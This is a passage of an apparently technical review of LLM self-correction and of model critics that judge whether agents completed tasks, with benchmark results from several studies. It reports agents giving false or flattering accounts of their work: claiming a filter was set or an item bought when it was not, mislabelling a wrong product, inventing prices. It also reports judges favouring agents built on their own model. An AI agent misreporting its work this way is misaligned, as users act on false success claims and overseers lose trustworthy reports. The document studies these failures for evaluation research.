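Other methods from the same period had a model review and revise its own answers, often with good results. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined how much of the gain came from outside help. They prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

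| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5, answer key decides when to stop | 84.3% | 89.7% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, model decides | 74.7% | 41.8% | 25% |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49% |
| GPT-4, answer key decides when to stop | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59% |
| GPT-4, model decides | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43% |

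Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. The model reviewed and revised its work in both conditions, so the comparison mainly measures the value of a correct verdict. Some of these gains would be worthless in practice. On a multiple-choice question, each "wrong" from the answer key eliminates an option, so even a model guessing at random would improve.

Without the answer key, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. GPT-3.5's score fell most on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are plausible and the request for a review may have led it to pick another. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request with GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised its score on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from GSM8K and 100 from HotpotQA, so its losses there amount to 13 and 6 questions.

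Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that relied on known answers. That is true of its HotPotQA experiment, but its HumanEval result came from tests that the model wrote without seeing the benchmark's tests. Their objection is narrower than their paper's title suggests, and it doesn't rule out gains when a model can run its work and see the result.

They raise two more objections that apply to critiques. The first is that a method calling a model nine times should be compared with a majority vote among nine independent answers. On GSM8K, three copies of a model that debated their answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a vote among nine reached 88.2%.

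The other objection is that a critique may only supply instructions missing from the first prompt. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own text, reported a rise from 44% to 67% on a task that requires a text to include a given list of concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the missing requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

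### GPT-4 against a checker that makes no mistakes

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle, with 100 instances of each, for which a program can check any proposed answer exactly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours points so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to restack a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same problems by renaming the actions and objects.

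After each answer, a separate call to GPT-4 judged and criticised it. If the verdict was "wrong", the next prompt included all the earlier answers and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, the checking program replaced GPT-4 as the critic and reported only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or all the errors. In the last variant, GPT-4 received the original prompt each time, without any history or feedback, until the program accepted an answer.

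| Solved out of 100 | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as critic | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checking program, verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checking program, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checking program, all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Checking program, same prompt up to 15 times | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
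| Checking program, same prompt up to 25 times | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Results got worse on three of the four puzzles when GPT-4 critiqued its own answers. In two of them, the main cause was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers, so the loop discarded them and ended with a worse one when the rounds ran out. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans for Mystery Blocksworld.

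GPT-4 judged 87% of Game of 24 answers correctly, accepting 10.4% of wrong answers and rejecting 20.7% of right ones. But only 5% of its own first answers were right, so at these error rates only about 29% of the first answers it accepted would be right. The retry loop did even worse than expected from these error rates. Stechly and colleagues measured them on 1,000 puzzles but ran the loop on the hardest 100, where the critic may have made more mistakes.

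In the runs with the checking program, whose verdict is always right, critiques added nothing on three of the puzzles. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong worked as well as listing the errors, and so did asking the original question again. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come mostly from making many guesses and checking them reliably, and they describe the differences between the levels of feedback as very small.

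That doesn't fit their Blocksworld results. Naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72. Perhaps feedback on a plan is easier to use than feedback on a colouring. If the third move is impossible because another block is in the way, the error identifies the step to change, whereas recolouring one point can easily create a new clash elsewhere.

All of these critiques were accurate, because a program wrote them. GPT-4's own critiques were much less reliable. On graph colouring, they often mentioned connections that didn't exist. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

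### Retests on later models

The strongest model available to these early researchers was GPT-4, which is now more than three years old. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) returned to Blocksworld with models from October 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of 600 problems in one attempt and 85.5% after up to ten rounds of its own criticism. When a program that checks plans exactly judged them instead, the model solved 91.5%. Self-criticism therefore achieved 86% of the gain from exact checking, compared with about a third for GPT-4 in the earlier study.

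The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Bohnet and colleagues gave the model worked examples of both planning and checking. Two other models they tested without the checking examples still made large gains, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

Much of the improvement came from the critic's instructions. The critic is given the formal rules of the puzzle and told to go through the actions in order, looking up each one's preconditions, checking that they hold and writing out the resulting state. On a set of slightly larger problems, this raised the success rate from about 56% without a critic to 79.5%. The rate was 64.0% when the critic was told to verify each action but not given the rules or the detailed steps, and 57.5% when it was told only to evaluate carefully and reason step by step.

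The early negative results may therefore be due as much to vague prompts as to the models. But the detailed prompt, like the one for Odyssey's critic, is close to a hand-coded checker written in English, so the method suits tasks with explicit rules. Even among such tasks, it did less well on a harder set of mazes with keys and locked rooms, where self-criticism gained 3.8 points and exact checking gained 12.6. Nearly all of the critic's remaining errors were false acceptances, whereas GPT-4's problem with graph colouring was false rejections.

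None of these were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Lu and colleagues, who found the smallest gains when a model checks itself, also compared two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models before and after this kind of training. The training made the models better at solving problems, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking themselves. They became better at checking answers from other model families, especially in the newer generation.

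Checking helped more in mathematics and logic puzzles than in questions of fact, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found only marginal gains from adding self-correction to reasoning models. This is weaker evidence about reasoning models because its main example, DeepSeek-V3, is a general-purpose model that learned some of its reasoning patterns from a dedicated reasoning model.

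These retests suggest that rechecking a finished answer still adds little, though now probably because reasoning models have already checked it. But Lu and colleagues tested only single answers, not the work of agents, and they used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026. For agents, *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models were lenient towards their own actions, and that reasoning for longer did not reliably reduce this leniency.

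*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that gains from outside feedback don't show that a model can find its own mistakes. A developer who only wants the agent to finish more tasks can still use outside feedback, including feedback from a different model.

### A separate critic for web agents

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate critic to the Reflexion loop. The agent was GPT-4, working on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, with a hand-coded checker for each task. The agent read each page as structured text. The critic received the task, the list of actions, the agent's reply and a screenshot of the final page, so it judged partly from evidence the agent had not used.

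One version of the critic was GPT-4V, which accepts images. In another, a small vision model described the screenshot and Mixtral, an open language model, judged the description. The vision model wasn't shown the task, because when it was, it tended to describe things that would have been relevant but weren't on the page.

The agent completed 15.6% of the tasks on its own. Up to three rounds of Reflexion raised this to about 18% with the Mixtral critic and about 20% with the GPT-4V critic, relative gains of 16% and 29%. Pan and colleagues also ran the loop with WebArena's own checker and treat that result as the upper bound. The GPT-4V critic, which produced the larger gain, was also more accurate. It agreed with WebArena's checker on 80.6% of attempts, compared with 74.4% for the Mixtral critic.

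Those accuracies are less impressive than they look. Pan and colleagues measured them on attempts by an agent with a reported success rate of 14.4%, so a critic that rejected everything would have been right about 86% of the time. It would also be useless in a retry loop, because it would never let the agent stop. The GPT-4V critic was less accurate than that but still helped, because it recognised some of the successes. Later researchers tested the same evaluator against expert reviewers, which gives a better idea of its errors.

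Pan and colleagues used only the verdict and discarded the critic's explanation. When the critic rejected an attempt, the GPT-4 agent wrote its own reflection on its mistake and tried again. The gain therefore came from the verdict, the agent's reflection and the retry.

Passing on the explanation might have helped further, but it could also have misled the agent. Pan and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and found faulty reasoning in about 10% of them. In one case, the critic rightly failed an agent that had reported spending on food, but attributed the failure to not adding up the prices. The agent's actual mistake was including orders that weren't for food.

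Pan and colleagues also tested the verdict without retries or reflections. They had a phone agent attempt a set of training tasks, had the critic judge each step, and then trained the agent further on the steps the critic approved. On 96 Android test tasks, the original agent completed 15. Training on all of its own steps raised this to about 19, and training on only the approved steps raised it to 26. In a similar experiment on an iPhone simulator, the corresponding results were 8, 11 and 14 out of 52 tasks. Training with and without the filter used the same kind of data, so the filtering accounts for the extra successes, and it relied only on the critic's verdicts.

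### Which mistake costs more

Pan and colleagues report from a preliminary study that false rejections did more damage than false acceptances. An agent that has to redo a successful attempt nearly always fails the second time, while after a false acceptance it only loses the chance to try again. For programming, however, Shinn and colleagues prefer false rejections, because the model may notice that a test is wrong and keep its code, whereas after a false acceptance it submits a wrong program at once.

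Both can be right, because the harm from each error depends on the probability *q* that a retry succeeds. Rejecting a success loses a finished task with probability 1 − *q*, while accepting a failure misses a success that a retry would have produced with probability *q*. If *q* is 20%, as it might be on WebArena, a false rejection is on average four times as harmful as a false acceptance. If *q* is above 50%, the false acceptance is more harmful. A programming agent can also keep its old file, which further reduces the harm of a false rejection. This protection is incomplete, since Reflexion lowered the score on MBPP although most of the rejected programs were correct.

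This calculation counts only completed tasks. A user who hears that a failed task is done may act on it, and a benchmark's success rate doesn't measure the resulting harm.

### A verdict and an explanation for desktop agents

Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, passed the critic's explanation to the agent as well. They wrote 1,260 tasks, 30 for each of 42 applications that come with macOS. The tasks ranged from opening the calendar to filtering an app store for free apps and opening the first result. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, OpenAI's Operator and the open model UI-TARS attempted them.

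A vision-language model received the task and the final screenshot, and returned "done" or "not done" with a short reason. If the verdict was "not done", the agent received the reason and made one more attempt, continuing from the current state of the desktop. A Reflexion agent in ALFWorld instead starts again from the beginning.

| Accuracy of the critic's verdicts | OpenAI Operator | Claude Computer Use | UI-TARS | Average |
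|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 71% | 73% | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68% | 66% | 70% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 69% | 64% | 65% |
| InternVL 2-8B | 62% | 67% | 61% | 63% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 56% | 61% | 52% | 56% |

The reported accuracy of "up to 73%" is the best of 15 combinations of critic and agent. The average is 65%, and a coin toss would score 50%. Sumyk and Kosovan call the critics reliable, but a critic that is wrong about a third of the time would be a poor replacement for a checker.

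The largest gain in task success was 61% and the mean was 27%, both relative to the agent's success rate without feedback. With the mean gain, an agent that completed 40% of its tasks would reach about 51%. Agents with low initial success rates, including Claude Computer Use, gained the most, partly because the same number of extra successes is a larger percentage increase for an agent that started with fewer.

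All five critics improved the results, including LLaVA, whose verdicts on UI-TARS were correct only 52% of the time. Verdicts that poor carry little information, so much of the gain with LLaVA may have come from more time on the task. An agent that stopped one click too early can finish the job after almost any prompt to continue. Sumyk and Kosovan report no runs in which the agent got a second attempt without feedback, or got the verdict without the explanation. Their experiment supports giving desktop agents another attempt, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verdict, the explanation or the extra steps.

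## AgentRewardBench: model critics and rule-based checks against expert reviewers

Pan and colleagues measured how often their web critic agreed with WebArena's hand-coded checker. This method counts every disagreement as the critic's error, even when the checker is wrong. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had people judge the runs and compared both the critics and the checkers with those verdicts.

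Agents built on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) produced 1,302 trajectories on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. The benchmarks were WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images; AssistantBench, which uses live websites; and WorkArena and WorkArena++, which use ServiceNow, a platform for office work such as handling IT requests. Six researchers with experience of web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. They recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

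The 89.3% expert agreement mentioned earlier comes from GPT-4o's WebArena runs, which a second expert also labelled. The paper on the Universal Verifier, a later web critic, disputes some of the labels. The results below cover the 1,106 runs in the test set, which Li also analysed.

Lù and colleagues scored 12 critics. Two were versions of Pan and colleagues' critic, rebuilt on GPT-4o. A third, NNetNav, has a model summarise how the page changed at each step before it rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success. The other nine share a simpler design with only one model call. The model receives the goal, each action with the agent's stated reasoning, and the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements.

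### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

The experts counted 295 successes and 811 failures in the test set. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall (the share of successes that a checker accepts).

| | Precision | Recall | Successes rejected | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 130 | 32 |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 50 | 106 |
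| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 70 | 99 |
| Pan and colleagues' critic, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 84 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 30 | 147 |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 52 | 220 |

The rules made 162 mistakes and the GPT-4o critic made 156, so both were right about 85% to 86% of the time. But four fifths of the rules' mistakes were successful runs marked as failures, while two thirds of the critic's were failed runs marked as successes.

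No critic reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures. The GPT-4o critic accepted only 13% of failures, but failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one, so these errors still made up a large share of the runs it accepted.

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks.

| | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | GPT-4o critic: precision | GPT-4o critic: recall |
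|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 100% | 91.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 38.5% | 63.0% | 55.8% |
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% | 70.2% | 89.1% |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 58.2% | 63.0% | 86.1% |
| AssistantBench | 25.0% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 87.5% |

On WorkArena's basic tasks, the rules accepted no failures and missed only three successes, leaving little for a critic to improve. On WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer ones, the rules missed most of the successes and the critic missed 44%. The AssistantBench figures are weak evidence because the experts found only eight successes there. No critic was best on every benchmark.

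### Why a rule rejects a valid result

One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent might reply that the national park closest to Portland is Acadia National Park. The checker rejects this correct answer because it requires the reply to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

A programmer could relax the rule to accept any reply containing that name, but the rule would then pass a reply that listed several parks. Writing a rule is harder when a task has several valid outcomes. If a user asks the agent to find a listing for a Google Pixel phone and make an offer, a rule written for one listing may reject an offer on another that fits equally well.

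Of the 909 runs that the rules marked as failures, the experts judged 14% successful. This is close to the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found on a different set of benchmarks. The rules also marked 32 failed runs as successes, 17 of them on WebArena.

### How a critic comes to accept a failure

Lù and colleagues describe four kinds of error by GPT-4o critics. In an example of one kind, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right box, put it in the cart and stopped. In its closing message, it reported only that it had found the cereal, but the critic wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" it.

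In another case, the agent had to filter a list by ID number. After several failed attempts, it wrote that the filter was in place, although it wasn't. The critic repeated the claim and passed the run. A third agent had to open the product in the second row and second column on a page. It opened the second product in the first row but described it as the one the user wanted. The critic had no screenshot and accepted the description.

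In the last example, the critic was wrong even though the agent made no false claim. The user wanted to know the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent brought up the answer on the screen but reported the task as impossible instead of replying. The critic detected the travel time but not the missing reply.

These examples show how a critic can go wrong but not how often each error occurs. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini judged the same runs with different views of the final page, which gives a better idea of how much the critics relied on the agent's account.

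| What the critic received besides the actions and reasoning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

When the critic judged only from the agent's actions and reasoning, without seeing the page, its precision was less than four points below the best result. Seeing the page mainly helped it recognise successes. It helped much less with detecting failures, where a critic most needs evidence independent of the agent's account.

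Lù and colleagues tested four models with the accessibility tree and with the screenshot. The tree gave higher recall for all four, but neither input gave consistently higher precision. They suggest that supplying both together distracts the critic, but precision with both was only 2.4 points lower than with the screenshot alone, and recall was higher.

The critics also answered the questions about side effects and loops. The experts found possible side effects in 72 test runs, and the GPT-4o critic with the accessibility tree caught 66 of these. But it flagged more than three quarters of all runs, so only 7.7% of its warnings were correct. The best precision for any critic was 14.1%. A critic could in principle notice the deleted note that the `file_exists` test misses, but with these critics that warning would have been hard to pick out from the many false alarms. They were much better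 at spotting loops, where the same GPT-4o critic had 80% precision and 97% recall.

### Which error matters more

When researchers use a checker to score agents, its two kinds of error partly cancel out, because accepting a failure raises the measured success rate and rejecting a success lowers it. This helped the GPT-4o critic, whose errors were less one-sided than those of the rule-based checks.

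| Agent's model | Success rate according to experts | GPT-4o critic | GPT-4o critic, corrected | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 35.6% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 26.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (no VisualWebArena tasks) | 17.0% | 17.5% | 6.3% | 13.3% |

Overall, the critic ranked the agents in the same order as the experts, while the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. On WebArena alone, both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, although Lù and colleagues present this reversal as a fault of the rules. The experts judged GPT-4o successful on 42.3% of tasks there and Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%, compared with 25.6% and 29.5% under the rules and 50.0% and 52.6% under the critic.

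A researcher who knows a critic's error rates can try to correct its score. With *p*, *r* and *f* as defined earlier, the critic accepts a share *a* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f* of the runs. Solving for the true success rate gives:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

The corrected column uses the critic's average error rates, *r* = 17% and *f* = 13%. The correction brings the estimates for three agents closer to the experts' figures but makes the estimate for Llama 3.3 far too low. The formula only works if the critic's error rates are the same for each agent, and Li found that they weren't. It is safer to have people label a sample of each agent's runs and estimate the critic's error rates for each agent separately.

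For filtering training data, accepted failures matter more than rejected successes, because an agent trained on failed runs learns to make the same mistakes. The rules would have supplied 197 runs, 16% of them failures, and the GPT-4o critic 351 runs, 30% of them failures. A developer can make up for rejected successes by collecting more runs, unless the rejections follow a pattern. For example, if a rule always rejects full-sentence answers, the training data will contain only short ones. Rejected successes do more harm in reinforcement learning, where the agent also learns from attempts marked as failures. The critic had the advantage there, since only 7% of the runs it rejected were successes.

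When a checker decides whether an agent should stop, the better choice between the critic and the rules again depends on *q*, the probability that a retry succeeds. Suppose each rejected run gets one retry and the agent loses its earlier work. The critic's mistakes then lead to 50(1 − *q*) + 106*q* fewer completed tasks, and the rules' mistakes lead to 130(1 − *q*) + 32*q* fewer. The two losses are equal when *q* is about 52%. When *q* is 20%, the critic's mistakes lose 61 tasks and the rules' mistakes lose 110.

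The agents in this test succeeded on at most a third of their first attempts, so the critic would probably have been better for deciding when to stop. A user who would act on a false report of success, such as by assuming the cereal is on its way, might still prefer the stricter rules. But those rules exist only because the benchmarks' designers worked out the expected results in advance.

### Critics on desktop software

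*CUARewardBench* extended this kind of test to the desktop in October 2025. People labelled 272 runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Linux programs such as spreadsheets, image editors and mail clients. The most precise single critic, the open model GLM-4.5V, reached 82.9% precision and 77.0% recall.

That precision is much higher than the web critics' 70% because about half of these runs were successes, compared with 27% in AgentRewardBench. GLM-4.5V accepted 16.5% of the failed runs, a higher share than the GPT-4o web critic did. With the same error rates and only 27% successes, its precision would have been about 63%.

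The wording of the prompt changed how often the model rejected successes and accepted failures. When a prompt asked GLM-4.5V to describe each screenshot and then decide whether the task was complete, the model accepted 93% of successes and 29% of failures. A stricter prompt, which also asked it to identify redundant steps and the first error, lowered these figures to 77% and 17%. A developer can therefore choose a prompt to suit the use, such as the stricter one for filtering training data.

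*CUARewardBench* also tested a system that gives a verdict only when three critics, made from two models and the two prompts, all agree, and otherwise abstains. It decided about two thirds of the runs and was right on 92% of those. Its precision rose to 89.8%, but it accepted only 57% of the successes, about the same share as the web benchmarks' rules. The system may suit a developer who can discard the undecided runs, but an agent relying on it would get no verdict about a third of the time.

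In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) tested five models as critics on benchmarks for three operating systems. They had tested the same models in their earlier study of macOS tasks. The critics received only the task and the final screenshot.

| Accuracy | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
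| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

All five critics were much more accurate on macOSWorld than on the other two benchmarks, so a critic's accuracy on one set of tasks doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own checkers. If those checkers reject as many valid results as the web rules did, some of the critics' apparent errors are correct verdicts. The accuracy figures also don't show how many errors were failures the critic accepted and how many were successes it rejected.

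Sumyk and Kosovan also asked each critic how confident it was and graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). GPT-4o scored 0.091 on Windows Agent Arena, although 29% of its verdicts there were wrong. If it answered "done" whenever its stated probability was above 50%, these figures imply that it was on average at most 56% confident in its wrong verdicts. A developer could then catch most of the errors by sending uncertain cases to a person. Such accurate self-assessment would be surprising, and it needs to be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

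### OSReward and the models of 2026

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with more recent models in *OSReward*. Agents from four model families produced 1,019 runs on websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu Linux, and 43% succeeded. Three people labelled each run independently. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had neither found nor confirmed it in the environment, whereas a rule that only compares answers would pass a lucky guess.

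Each of 27 models acted as a critic in a single call that included the task, the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots. Sun and colleagues also report results on a hard subset of 284 runs, most of which the human labellers had disagreed about.

| Critic | Accuracy, all runs | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy, hard runs | Hard failures accepted | Hard successes rejected |
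|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11% | 9% | 69.7% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12% | 8% | 67.3% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 20% | 3% | 57.0% | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 8% | 27% | 63.0% | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31% | 3% | 39.4% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 54% | 0.2% | 31.1% | 98% | 1% |
| Rejecting every run | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% |

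GPT-4o accepted 31% of the failures in OSReward as successes but only 13% of those in AgentRewardBench, so OSReward's failures seem harder to detect. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11% of the OSReward failures, about a third as many as GPT-4o. The newer critics are clearly better, and comparing the two benchmarks' headline figures would understate the improvement.

On the hard runs, Claude Opus 4.8 was no more accurate than a critic that rejects everything. It recognised 70% of the successes, but it accepted 60 successes and 60 failures, so its precision was 50%. The result shows that the critic's errors are concentrated in runs that people also find difficult. It doesn't show how the critic would perform in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues chose these runs for their difficulty and deliberately included more failures.

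Individual labellers were not much more reliable than the critics. Before the senior review, two labellers agreed on 83.3% of runs. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 91% of the time, roughly the same as the best critics. But they probably tended to make mistakes on the same runs, which would make their individual accuracy lower. The agreement figure also includes runs that the reviewers later discarded for poor quality, which may have been harder to judge.

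Both leading critics date from spring 2026. In October, *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still reported these two models' scores as the highest for single-call critics. Its own method, which looks for further evidence, reached 73.1% on the hard runs. Newer models may do better, but more reasoning by the same model changed little. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the full set rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting.

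### What the newer critics still miss

Accepting an incomplete task was the most common error for every model in *OSReward* and made up two thirds of all errors. In one such run, the agent had to run `git status`, but the command never appeared in the terminal. The agent's account still made the work look finished. In another, the agent saved a spreadsheet with a plausible-looking formula that returned zero, even though the source data clearly wasn't zero.

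Sun and colleagues attribute this leniency to the critics' reliance on the agent's text. When they removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the input, 23% of the verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average. Using different screenshots changed only 5% to 7% of the verdicts, no more than rerunning the same critic with some randomness.

The experiment shows that the text matters a great deal, but not that it does more harm than good. When Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning but kept the actions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. If the agents' claims mostly misled the critics, accuracy should have risen. A critic probably needs the text to understand what the agent did, so the remedy may be to have it check each claim against other evidence.

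Combining critics helped little, because they tended to fail on the same runs. A majority vote among the top three was about one point more accurate than the best critic alone. Sun and colleagues also note that at least one critic gave the correct verdict on 99% of runs. That figure is less promising than it sounds, since two critics, one that always accepts and one that always rejects, would together reach 100%.

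The newer critics also remained poor at noticing side effects. When they rated whether the agent had done anything outside the task in successful runs, GPT-5.5 did best, with a balanced score of 58.7%. Giving every run the same rating would score 50%.

Hand-coded rules also still reject valid results. Sun, Yu and colleagues found 28 cases where their critic accepted a result that OSWorld's official checker rejected. They concluded that the agent had succeeded in about 18 of them. In *OSReward*, critics agreed less often with OSWorld's checker than with the checkers for phone and web tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to lenient critics, but errors by the checker may explain part of it.

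### The price of a verdict

At list prices, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $86 to judge the 1,019 runs, or 8 cents each. GPT-5.5 cost about 4 cents per run and Gemini 3 Flash about 0.2 cents. Even Opus, the most expensive critic, was far cheaper than the human labelling, which took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run, including the three independent readings and the later reviews.

The cost matters more in training, where an agent may need tens of thousands of verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest reinforcement learning run would need 51,200 verdicts, costing about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. Their small open critic, OS-Shepherd-9B, would do the same work for about $68. They trained it on nearly 100,000 examples on which several strong critics had agreed.

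Training cut the share of failures that the small model accepted from 40% to 14%, but raised the share of successes it rejected from 1% to 13%. Its overall accuracy of 86.1% was close to that of Gemini 3 Flash, which cost about 50% more. On the hard runs, it still accepted 42% of the failures, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8.

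## The Universal Verifier: cutting false acceptances on web tasks

In AgentRewardBench, more than 30% of the runs that each critic accepted were failures. Microsoft Research and the browser-automation company Browserbase released the Universal Verifier, a critic for web agents, in April 2026 to try to bring false acceptances close to zero. Its designers compared it with two existing critics, WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge, which had each agreed with people about 85% of the time when they were introduced.

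### Two earlier critics for live websites

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a web agent, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and a GPT-4V critic to score the results. Live sites change, and only 22% of the tasks have a stable answer that a program could look for. The critic received the task, the agent's final answer and its screenshots, but not its actions. It agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 runs (kappa 0.70) when given all the screenshots, and on 75.3% when given only the last one.

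Under its prompt, the critic should go by the screenshots when they contradict the answer, but accept anything in the answer that no screenshot shows. An agent that invents a price can therefore pass as long as the real price doesn't appear in any screenshot.

He and colleagues also had GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each judge agents built on all three models. Every judge gave the highest success rate to the agent built on its own model. Claude 3 Opus gave its own agent a success rate of 61.6%, while the other two gave it 52.8% and 55.4%.

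Researchers still use this critic. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) calls it the standard protocol and applies it to the last 15 screenshots, using GPT-4o in place of the deprecated GPT-4V.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites. They tested WebVoyager's evaluator on the five agents that return a final answer. It agreed with people only 73.9% of the time with GPT-4o and 78.7% with o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They attribute much of the disagreement to false claims in the agents' final answers, which their own evaluator, WebJudge, doesn't read.

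WebJudge first lists the key points of the task. In a separate call, it describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, keeping those rated 3 or higher. A final call uses the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to give the verdict. With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. A judge that rejected every run would have scored about 61%, since the agents succeeded on 39% of tasks on average.

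Leaving out the final answer keeps an agent's false claims from misleading WebJudge, but WebJudge then can't detect when an agent finds the right page and reports the wrong figure, or reports nothing. WebJudge can also be too strict. Its prompt tells it to fail an agent that types requirements into a search box when the agent should have used the site's filters. On AgentRewardBench, the o4-mini version reached 82.0% precision and 47.8% recall, both slightly worse than the benchmarks' own rules. With GPT-4o, precision was 73.7% and recall was 71.2%.

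### One task through the pipeline

The Universal Verifier also sorts screenshots by relevance, but it checks the agent's claims against what the screenshots show. In one example from its designers, a user asks an agent to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon.

The first call sees only the task and writes a rubric, which is a list of separately checkable requirements. The rubric for this task has three: identify the recommended face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the "critical point" but no further. The critical point is the step that would commit the user to a transaction, which an agent shouldn't take without explicit permission. Each requirement is worth points. A second call checks how the requirements depend on one another, and a third scores each requirement from the written record of the agent's actions, without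 screenshots.

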